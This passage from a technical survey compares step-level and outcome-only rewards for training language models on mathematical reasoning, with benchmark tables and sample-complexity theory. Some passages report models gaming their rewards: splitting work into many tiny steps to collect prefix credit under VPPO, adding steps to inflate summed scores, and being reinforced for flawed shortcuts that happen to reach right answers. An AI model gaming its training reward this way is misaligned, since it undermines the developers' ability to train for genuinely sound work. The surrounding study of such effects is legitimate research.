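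| Training | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Outcome plus equal penalties (−0.1) | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Outcome plus separate penalties (−0.05 and −0.1) | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

The full method beat GRPO by an average of 1.0 point across the four columns. On the other prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, it led by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

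The third row is a control because equal penalties repeat the outcome on the first token of every tactic, without showing where a proof went wrong. This version still beat GRPO by 0.5 points on average, so about half of the full method's gain does not depend on Lean's step verdicts. This is plausible because the location of the error has little effect on the weights. If one of four proofs succeeds, the first token of each tactic gets an extra +0.75 in the successful proof. In a failed proof, it gets −0.30 before the error and −0.35 from the error on, a difference of only 0.05.

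On STP-Lean, using the tactic scores alone did worse than combining them with the outcome. Adding up the scores of all later tactics also did worse than the combination, with 55.3% and 57.5% on MiniF2F, close to GRPO's results. Kim and Yun reject such sums because later rewards could make up for a faulty step, although nothing after an error can make the proof valid.

One of their failure cases shows the limits of checking whether steps are valid. In an olympiad problem about an unknown function, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, then called a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that could not handle the problem. Only that last tactic produced an error. The substitutions were valid but did not advance the proof, and the method gave them the milder penalty. True advantages would have shown where the chance of success fell.

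### Penalising only what follows the first error

For reasoning in prose, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a learned grader only to locate the first error. People can agree on where that is, whereas a score of 0.6 for a step has no clear meaning. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives correct responses a reward of 1. In an incorrect response, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's mean but, unlike the GRPO baseline, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the main comparison changes both the rewards and how they are normalized.

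In the integral example, four of the ten responses succeed, one slips in the computation and five make a wrong substitution. Suppose the steps are equally long and the grader marks each wrong substitution as an error. After averaging over the tokens of each response, the group's mean is 0.52. The routine first step then gets +0.48 in successes and −0.02 in failures, instead of +0.6 and −0.4. Its mean squared weight falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so a routine step causes much less noise.

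But a wrong substitution may be valid mathematics that doesn't help, and checking correctness, as Lean does, doesn't measure progress. If the grader accepts the substitution and finds the first error in step 3, the group's mean rises to 0.6. The right substitution then gets +0.3 on average and the wrong one −0.1. The gap between them is 0.4, compared with 0.8 under GRPO before normalisation, so the signal on the most important choice is halved.

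Liu and colleagues offer evidence that the correct opening of a failed response is often worth keeping. They took incorrect responses to 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, cut each one before its first error and sampled 32 continuations from each. This produced at least one correct solution to eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 full attempts. However, the comparison favors the openings, because a problem with 32 failed responses received up to 1,024 continuations but only 32 attempts from scratch.

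The training comparison used competition problems, eight responses per prompt and a limit of 4,096 tokens. A run took about 384 GPU-hours for the 4-billion-parameter models and 768 for the larger one. The grader added roughly 10% to the time per training step. The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Average grader score added to the final reward | Share of correct steps added to the final reward | VPPO |
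|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking mode | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the gain came from one contest, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. On all three models, adding the grader's average score to the final reward gave worse results than using no grader.

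The method in the fourth column is a weaker test of step rewards than its name suggests. With the constants that Liu and colleagues obtained from its developers, an incorrect response can earn a reward of at most about 0.00005, even if nearly all its steps are correct. The share of correct steps can therefore noticeably affect training only when every response in the group is incorrect, because GRPO then magnifies the tiny differences in reward by dividing them by their standard deviation.

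VPPO also provides evidence for each of DeepSeek's objections. It defines steps by asking the model to number them, which works only if the model keeps to that format. Its grader, a 7-billion-parameter model, found the exact first error in 63.2% of incorrect solutions on a test set with human labels. It placed the error too early in 25.0%, too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Liu and colleagues regard placing the error too early as harmless because every rewarded step is still correct, but the method penalises correct steps between the reported and the actual error.

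The problem described in the third objection occurred during training. When VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, the model learned to split its work into many small steps, so correct text that would have shared a step with an error counted as a separate correct step. To prevent this, VPPO gives no reward for a stretch of text equal in length to the prompt, just before the error. This change greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this length empirically.

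These tests used short, numbered solutions. In longer reasoning, a model may make an error, correct it and fail later for another reason. VPPO would then penalise the correction as well, since it comes after the first error.

### Doing without a grader

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids all three objections by adding no step reward. Its method, OAR, redistributes the GRPO weight among the tokens of a response, giving more to tokens that influence the final answer and less to those with little influence, while keeping the average weight the same. OAR-P, the more accurate version, measures influence by replacing each token with a blank and recording how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. OAR-G takes less compute because it estimates this change for all tokens at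 once from a gradient.

However, influence doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. In the failed response with the right substitution, the substitution strongly affects the answer, so OAR penalizes it more, even though its true advantage is positive. These errors cancel on average only if competing choices at the same point get similar multipliers. OAR therefore works more like the probability mask in Guo and colleagues' Segment Policy Optimization than like a value estimate.

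The scores below are averages across five mathematics benchmarks, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They also include the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 32 attempts.

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Higher for uncertain tokens | 52.5% | 57.9% |
| OAR-G | 53.2% | 59.2% |
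| OAR-P | 53.7% | 59.5% |

Random weights lower the score by at most half a point, which suggests that GRPO still works at these lengths when much of the credit is assigned inaccurately. A simple rule based on the model's uncertainty accounts for half of OAR-P's gain on the first model and about a quarter on the second. OAR-P's extra calculations make the update stage take 4.2 times as long per token, compared with 1.4 times for OAR-G.

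The gain also depends on the threshold that separates weak from strong influence. On 500 MATH problems, OAR-G scored 78.1% with a threshold of 0.3 and 74.2% with 0.7, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. OAR-G scored 70.1% without the boost for influential tokens. Without the reduction for other tokens, training became unstable and the final score was 61.3%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who are a different group from the developers of TPPO, do add a step reward, but take it from the policy itself. After every step, the program appends the known correct answer and measures its average log-probability per token. A step earns a reward, the marginal information gain (MIG), only if it raises this number above its previous maximum. Otherwise the model could lower its confidence and then collect a reward for restoring it. Let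 $\ell_0$ be the log-probability before the first step and $\ell_k$ the one after step $k$. The rewards in a response with $K$ steps then add up to

$$\max(\ell_0, \ell_1, \dots, \ell_K) - \ell_0.$$

This can change the goal, even though it resembles a potential, because its final value differs between responses. A response may earn credit because the correct answer briefly seemed likely, even if the model then wrote a different one. A separate reward for the actual answer is meant to keep such responses from scoring highest.

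The method gives every reasoning token in a response the same weight, based on how the response's total reward compares with the rest of the group. The step rewards therefore add information without dividing credit among the steps. A variant that routes each reward to its own step averaged 64.4% on four text benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 64.9% for uniform weights. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that routing helped.

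In the same test, outcome and format rewards alone scored 63.9%, and MIG without an outcome reward scored 63.0%. The complete method reached 65.1%, partly because it also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the complete method's lead over outcome rewards grew to 2.7 points (73.5% against 70.8%). The additional scoring increased training time by 7%.

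In another comparison by Wang and colleagues, rewarding only the answer's likelihood after the full reasoning gave 60.5%, 2.5 points less than MIG without an outcome reward. They attribute the gap to step-by-step measurement. But both rewards apply to the whole reasoning, and $\ell_0$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when responses in a group are compared. The step measurements change the reward by letting MIG use the highest likelihood reached during the reasoning instead of the last.

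They also used an external process reward model to choose the best of 16 responses. This scored 77.5% on the text benchmarks with 7 billion parameters, more than any of the training methods achieved with one response. Generating and grading 16 responses takes more test-time compute, but the result fits DeepSeek's observation that step graders are good at choosing among finished responses. The policy cannot adapt to a grader used only after training.

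### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper on language models, provides the densest signal in common use. The student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher reports how probable it finds each token. Token $a_t$ contributes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

to the response's reward, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_k$ the current student. Training pushes the student towards tokens that the teacher finds more probable than the student does, and away from those it finds less probable. The signal doesn't need step boundaries or judgments of correctness. A teacher can also comment on a response that fails, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails.

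On-policy distillation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning once a teacher exists. In Qwen's 2025 technical report on Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter student trained with on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME competition in 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. These hours don't include training the teacher.

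Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, asked which model should receive the outcome rewards when problems with checkable answers are scarce. They compared two ways of using the same problems to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters. In the first, they trained the student directly with GRPO. In the second, they trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters with GRPO, then had the student learn from the teacher's responses, and finally had the teacher score the student's responses.

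| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter student | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Full teacher route | 79.3% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Teacher without GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| No initial training on the teacher's responses | 77.6% | 23.0% | 18.9% |
| Only training on the teacher's responses | 76.0% | 22.4% | 19.4% |

The third row shows that dense supervision alone is not enough. A student that learned from a larger teacher without GRPO training did worse than one trained directly with GRPO. The order was the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 55.4% on MATH with the teacher that had not gone through GRPO, 59.8% with direct GRPO and 62.1% with the GRPO-trained teacher. On two programming benchmarks with Qwen2.5 models, learning from the GRPO-trained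 teacher beat direct GRPO by 3.3 and 3.8 points.

Training on the teacher's responses first helps because the two models' token probabilities may otherwise be too far apart. If the student gives a token a probability of one half and the teacher gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is about −13, and a few such tokens can dominate the update. After this first stage brings the probabilities closer together, scoring the student's own responses corrects mistakes that the teacher would never make.

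Outcome rewards became useful for the student after this preparation. When Sang and colleagues held back half of the problems and used them for GRPO at the end, the student's MATH score rose from 75.4% to 78.5%. More training on problems the student had already seen raised the score to only 75.7%. Giving the held-back half to the teacher instead did 0.8 points better.

These results suggest using outcome rewards first to train the model that finds correct solutions most often. They do not show that dense rewards can replace outcome rewards, because the useful dense signal came from a teacher that had learned from outcomes. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% on MATH after GRPO, 9.1 points more than its student. A developer training the strongest available model has no better teacher to use. Developers of smaller models often do, but the comparison then includes the resources used to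 train the teacher and the benefit of what it learned in pretraining. Sang and colleagues fix the number of labelled problems, which they consider the scarce resource, so a developer with many problems and little compute faces a different choice.

### Did the baselines get the same chance?

Zhang's survey of credit assignment checks the literature against its own reporting checklist for such experiments and finds systematic gaps. What matters most here is whether the outcome-only baseline received as much compute and as much tuning as the step-reward method. The table covers the four recent methods that don't need a stronger teacher.

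| Method | Average lead over outcome-only training | Added training cost | Extra choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean tactic scores, STP-Lean | 1.0 points | almost none | two penalties, which token receives them |
| VPPO | 1.4 to 1.9 points | about 10% per training step | reward for the opening, unrewarded stretch, grader threshold |
| OAR-G, 7-billion-parameter models | 1.9 points | 40% more update time per token | threshold, size of the boost |
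| MIG, text benchmarks | 1.2 and 2.7 points | 7% more time | weights of the three training signals |

Extra compute probably explains little of the lead for methods that use only 7% or 10% more, since doubling GRPO's group from eight to 16 responses did not improve accuracy in the programming test described earlier. It could explain more of the lead for OAR-P and for progress rewards that require sampling from a second model.

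Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation for the reported leads, because every method adds choices that GRPO does not have, and some of them change scores by more than the lead. OAR-G's score on MATH differed by 3.9 points between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, and was below GRPO's at the worse setting. Li and colleagues compared thresholds on benchmarks that also appear in their main results, which can favour settings that happen to suit those problems. Liu and colleagues prevented negative weights on correct openings for one type of model but not for the others, because that worked better. The unrewarded stretch was also set to the length that performed best. Kim and Yun found that placing the tactic score on all tokens, instead of only the first, lowered MiniF2F accuracy with 64 attempts from 59.2% to 57.8%, which is no better than GRPO.

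Because the leads are small, random variation also matters. The MIG results come from single training runs. Sang and colleagues' margins of error, about 1.5 points on AIME 2024, reflect only variation between test problems, not between training runs.

A step-reward study could start from settings tuned for the baseline, GRPO, as VinePPO did in its comparison with PPO. It could then choose the new settings on separate problems and repeat both runs with several random seeds.

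## How much more data does theory say outcome rewards need?

Experiments that compare step rewards with outcome rewards test particular algorithms and settings. Theorists can ask more generally how many more responses a learner needs when it sees one score per response instead of one per step. Their answers range from a modest factor to an exponential one, because they make different assumptions about how good the starting model is and whether the learner can collect new responses as it improves.

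### Filling in the missing step scores

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner with a fixed set of responses, all sampled from one starting policy. It compares data that include a reward for each of the $H$ steps with data that include only the sum of those rewards.

Their method reconstructs the missing step rewards. On half of the data, the learner fits a reward function by least squares, so that the fitted step rewards add up to the known totals. It uses this function to fill in step rewards on the other half, then runs any algorithm that expects them. For a new policy $\pi$, the error from filling in is at most about

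$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average under the fitted rewards. The data contain $n$ responses, $C$ measures coverage, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The $|\mathcal R|$ candidate reward functions must include the true one.

Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^3 C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ responses. Even with step rewards, a learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ responses in the worst case. Apart from the logarithm, hiding the step rewards multiplies the number of responses needed by at most a power of the horizon. With 20 steps, $H^3$ is 8,000, whereas an exponential factor of $2^H$ would be about a million.

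A factor of 8,000 is still a lot of data, and if every token of a 10,000-token response counts as a step, $H^3$ is a trillion. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out an exponential increase in the data needed, but it can't be used to predict how many responses a training run needs. It gives only an upper bound, so the true number may be much lower. Outcome labels also take less work to collect. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a compliance assistant reaches a regulatory verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Step supervision requires a label for each step, from a human expert or a process reward model, while outcome supervision requires only the final verdict.

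### What coverage means

The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the new policy's probability of reaching that state and taking that action to the starting policy's probability of doing so. It is large if the new policy relies on actions that are rare in the data.

Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, the starting policy tosses a coin at each, and the new policy always chooses correctly. If the state records only the step number, the new policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to make each correct choice, so $C = 2$. But it is 1,048,576 times as likely to produce the complete correct sequence. Jia and colleagues prove that the single-step ratio is enough to analyse outcome data. A more obvious analysis uses the whole-sequence ratio, which suggests an exponential penalty.

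This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel. If one step's reward is 0.5 too high and another's is 0.5 too low, the totals still match, but a new policy might take the overrated step without the underrated one.

The proof relies on different paths passing through the same state. Suppose routes A and B both lead into a state, and routes C and D lead out of it. The total reward for B–D equals the total for A–D plus the total for B–C minus the total for A–C, so it can be computed from the other three. More generally, once the state is fixed, what happens before it and what happens after it vary independently, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the errors before and after the state. If the total error is always close to zero, neither part can vary much.

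If a state appears often in the data, the errors before and after it are therefore nearly constant. States without this property must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C$ times as often as they appear there. On a path that avoids these states, the partial errors stay fixed from one step to the next, and the total error stays small.

Written text has no such meeting points because the state is the whole prefix. Two different openings never lead to the same state, even if both derive the same equation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for models that write token by token, their coefficient essentially reduces to the ratio for whole responses. The theorem still holds, but $C$ may be very large for a weak starting model, with or without step scores.

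Their analysis also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that combine the steps in other ways and identifies conditions under which learning is still feasible.

Even with enough data, learning may take too long to be practical. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies supervised learning from either complete reasoning or only final answers. For a simple model that predicts each new bit from the last $d$ bits, over $d^2$ steps, learning from final answers alone requires about $d$ times as many examples as learning from complete reasoning, or 100 times as many for a chain of 10,000 steps ($d = 100$). Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn from the final answers alone, although one can learn from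 the complete reasoning.

### Which functions can safely serve as step rewards?

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ is a safe step reward. The reason is an identity that holds for every policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest outcome reward. For a written response, this follows because the advantages add up to $R - V^{\mu}(s_0)$ after the cancellation described earlier. The policy $\mu$ can be weak, strong or out of date. Errors in the estimated advantages still do harm, and the bound on that harm grows as the horizon gets longer and coverage gets worse.

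The same is not true of $Q^{\mu}$, the average reward after a step. Many process reward models predict $Q^{\mu}$, since they learn from the share of continuations that end correctly. Suppose a grader gives 0.6 for a partial proof and 1 for a complete one. After a safe first step, $\mu$ always earns 0.6. After an ambitious one, it completes the proof 10% of the time and otherwise earns nothing.

| Two-step solution | Outcome | Sum of $Q^{\mu}$ | Sum of advantages, if $\mu$ always plays safe |
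|---|---|---|---|
| Safe step, partial proof | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Ambitious step, complete proof | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4 |

Training on the sum of $Q^{\mu}$ would favour the partial proof. In the paper's counterexample, training on this sum likewise loses at least a third of the maximum reward. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a fixed number of steps, a correct response always has the highest sum, but if the model controls the number of steps, it can raise the sum by adding steps.

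### One correct path among a million

*Save the Good Prefix*, which proposes penalising only what follows the first error, also shows that the number of responses needed with outcome rewards can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Liu and colleagues consider a tree with $H$ steps, two actions at each step and a single correct path, and a model that starts by guessing uniformly. With outcome rewards, the expected number of responses before the model becomes reliable is at least on the order of $2^H/(\eta H)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a reward $\alpha$ for the correct part of each failed response, it is at most on the order of $(H/\eta\alpha)\log(H/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed failure rate.

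At 20 steps, a guesser succeeds once in 1,048,576 tries on average. The update rule in the proof changes nothing after a failure, as GRPO does when a whole group fails. After $i$ successes, the model makes each correct choice with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta i})$, so the average wait for the next success is

$$\left(1 + e^{-\eta i}\right)^{H}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, the model needs about a million tries to get its first success, 526 more for the second and 13 more for the third. Nearly all the tries come before the first success, when there is no credit to assign. After a success, giving the same weight to all 20 steps works very well, because every step on this path was necessary.

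The theorem covers one update rule, but no rule using only outcome rewards could do much better. Even a learner that never tried the same path twice would need about 524,000 tries on average to find the correct one. A learner given the position of the first error after each try could switch that choice and keep everything before it, so it would need 11 tries on average and at most 21. The last two figures assume an error detector that is always right, but the grader in the paper's experiments made mistakes.

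### When the learner collects its own responses

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove both a positive and a negative result for a learner that chooses what to try. The positive result depends on coverability, which is the coverage coefficient of the best data distribution anyone could choose to cover all candidate policies at once. If this number, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is small, their algorithm needs about

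$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

responses, where $d$ measures the size of the classes of functions it chooses from. This is only about $H$ times the bound for a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

In every round, the algorithm searches for the most optimistic combination of a value function and a reward function that still fits the data, then follows the resulting policy to collect more data. It has little in common with GRPO, and the paper describes this kind of search as computationally inefficient. When actions have deterministic effects, as in writing text, a simpler version needs only a value function, whose changes along a response must add up to the outcome.

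They also show that a learner can fail if it first fits step rewards and only then decides where to explore. A wrong reward model can keep the learner in states where it never sees the evidence that would correct the model. The two-stage method of Jia and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes the data already cover the relevant states.

The negative result concerns a family of two-step tasks whose reward function has $d$ parameters. A learner needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with step rewards, but with outcome rewards the number grows exponentially with $d$. Chen and colleagues show that the outcome-only version is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is zero unless the action points close to a hidden direction, which a random guess almost never does in high dimensions. The exponential growth comes from the complexity of the reward function, so a short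 horizon doesn't guarantee that outcome rewards are enough.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

In Liu and colleagues' tree, coverage and coverability are both about a million at 20 steps, because each of the 1,048,576 final choices belongs to a different path. The positive theorems are therefore consistent with the lower bound, which implies that a learner needs at least a million responses.

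How much first-error marks help also depends on who collects the data. Suppose the learner must work with a fixed set of coin-toss responses from this tree. With outcome scores, it needs a response that gets all 20 choices right, which takes about 1,048,576 responses. With perfect first-error marks, it needs one that gets only the first 19 right, since the mark then reveals the last choice. That takes about 524,288 responses, so the marks only halve the data needed. This fits the claim by Jia and colleagues that step scores bring no exponential advantage on fixed data. The marks save much more in online training because each new attempt can start from the correct part of earlier ones.

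A better starting model removes most of the difficulty. The table assumes that decisions are independent and that one wrong decision spoils the answer.

| Chance of getting each decision right | Success with 20 decisions | Success with 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 194 |
| 98% | 1 in 1.5 | 1 in 2.7 |

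A model that makes each of 50 decisions correctly 98% of the time already succeeds at the whole task 36% of the time, so a group of eight responses usually contains both successes and failures.

The coverage coefficient leads to the same conclusion. Let $p$ be the starting model's success rate on a problem, and let the target be the same model restricted to its correct responses. Each correct response is then $1/p$ times as likely as before, and no prefix becomes more than $1/p$ times as likely. The coverage coefficient for this target is therefore $1/p$, regardless of response length. It's 2.7 for the model with 98% accuracy and about a million for the guesser at 20 steps. The basic theorem of Jia and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that every candidate policy is covered, but a more cautious variant requires coverage only of an optimal policy.

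These calculations don't measure how many real decisions a response contains. If most tokens barely affect the outcome, the relevant horizon is much shorter than the response.

### At most one bit per response

Another way to estimate the cost is to count information. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, one right-or-wrong score carries on average

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is never more than 1, whatever the length of the response. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the information in seeing a correct answer to which the model assigned probability $p$.

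| Success rate | Bits from one outcome score | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 | 20 |

On hard problems, a demonstration contains the most information and an outcome score the least. The last row also explains the lower bound for the tree. Identifying one path among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. An outcome score provides 0.00002 bits per try, so this takes about a million tries. The position of the first error provides about 2 bits per try, so about ten tries are enough.

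*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) uses the argument to explain why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. At one bit per response, a million responses convey at most 125 kilobytes, which fits easily into a small adapter. On MATH and GSM8K, the smallest possible adapters, with roughly 0.01% to 0.1% as many parameters as the model, matched training all the weights. The result agrees with the argument but doesn't prove it, because a small change to the weights might also be enough if the model already has most of the skill. A test with denser rewards could show whether more bits per response require a larger adapter.

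The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from outcome rewards than from predicting the next token. To check the figure for pretraining, he notes that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage per token of training data. A 10,000-token response with a one-bit score provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less and within his range.

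In *How well does RL scale*, Ord connects this to the returns on compute. From published results for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, he infers that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute, whereas pretraining needed about 100 times more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Even if Ord's estimate is right, a shortage of suitable problems or poor exploration could produce the same slow returns, so the estimate is weak evidence that bits are the bottleneck.

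In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared learning from a final reward to sucking supervision through a straw. He also objected that a correct answer reinforces every wrong turn on the way to it. The straw comparison fits the one-bit limit. Reinforcing wrong turns is a problem of noise from uniform credit, which a perfect critic could reduce even though the checker would still provide at most one bit.

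### How many bits does a new skill need?

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the apparent conflict between these estimates and the success of reinforcement learning on language models. The estimates are upper bounds on how much information training can supply. Predicting whether that is enough also requires knowing how much information the model lacks.

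The amount of extra data needed varies enormously between tasks. A random ten-digit number takes 33 bits to specify. A model could learn it from one sentence of text, but finding it by guessing and checking would take billions of attempts. But if a model already uses ten solution strategies equally often and only one works, identifying that one takes just 3.3 bits, which the outcomes of seven or more responses could in principle supply. The choice of strategy may then affect thousands of tokens in every later response.

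For a single problem with one correct path, the missing information is $-\log_2 p$. This is 20 bits for the guesser with 20 decisions, but only 1.5 bits for the model that gets 98% of its 50 decisions right. Each outcome gives that model about 0.95 bits. There is no similar formula for a skill that carries over to new problems. A general habit, such as checking a result by substitution, might take few bits to select and help on thousands of problems, while unrelated facts each need separate information.

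Counting bits also leaves out what a model can work out for itself. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, a model may need thousands of tokens to find a solution that follows from what it already knew. If training on that success makes the model more likely to take the productive route next time, the training can save it a long search, even though the checker supplied at most one bit.

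## Does rewarding only the answer also reward sound reasoning?

The checker's one-bit reward depends only on the answer. A model that guesses a formula from three small cases and happens to be right earns the same reward as one that proves it. Training makes a step such as this guess more probable if its advantage is positive, meaning that the success rate is higher after the step than before it, even if the logic is bad.

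Suppose a flawed shortcut leads to the right answer 10% of the time, and the model chooses at the start whether to take it. The table shows the weights on two problems, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| | Problem solved 40% of the time | Problem solved 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weight when the shortcut succeeds (10%) | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| Weight when the shortcut fails (90%) | −0.4 | −0.05 |
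| Average weight on the shortcut | −0.30 | +0.05 |

On the easier problem, a lucky response still gets an advantage of +0.6, but the nine failures for every success outweigh it. On the harder problem, training makes the shortcut more common because it succeeds twice as often as the model usually does. Even a perfect critic would reinforce the shortcut there, because its true advantage is +0.05. Better credit assignment would only make that reinforcement less noisy.

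Training encourages the shortcut only while the model's success rate on the problem is below 10%. If the model also finds some sound solutions, which succeed far more often, its success rate rises above 10% and training begins to discourage the shortcut. If it never finds one, it comes to rely on the shortcut and its success rate settles at 10%.

Other flaws don't affect the answer. A false remark that the model never uses has an advantage of zero, so outcome rewards neither encourage nor remove it.

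### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured both kinds of error on grade-school problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. The outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated this process. The process-based model learned to imitate human-written solutions, so "process feedback" here did not mean a reward for each step. Human raters then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions per model, all with correct final answers.

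| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Imitation, then outcomes | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |

The lower end of each range counts only mistakes that both raters marked, and the upper end counts those that either marked. The ranges overlap a good deal, so the raters' disagreement is as large as the difference between the methods. The third row suggests that much of the difference came from the starting point, because outcome training barely changed how often the model's reasoning was flawed once it had learned from human solutions.

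One of the flawed solutions concerns a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then doubled the six and correctly answered that he uses 12 in two days. The wording is nonsense, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Training on outcomes could still teach a model to recognise sound steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether a solution's final answer would be correct. Its predictions at individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. They argue that this happened because recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer. When they used the reward model only to choose among the policy's solutions, the rate of flawed reasoning was 12.4%. Using it to train the policy as well lowered the rate to 5.5%. They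 warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

### The argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, even though it checks only answers. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a response with sound reasoning gets the right answer, $\beta$ the chance for a response with flawed reasoning, $p_c$ the share of responses with sound reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average weights are

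$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

This follows from subtracting the group's mean reward, $p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$, from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$. The main assumption is that $\alpha > \beta$, which they call logical coherence. This assumption is mild because they define sound reasoning as both accurate and complete, and a complete, valid derivation nearly always ends in the right answer. They acknowledge that it can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce correct answers.

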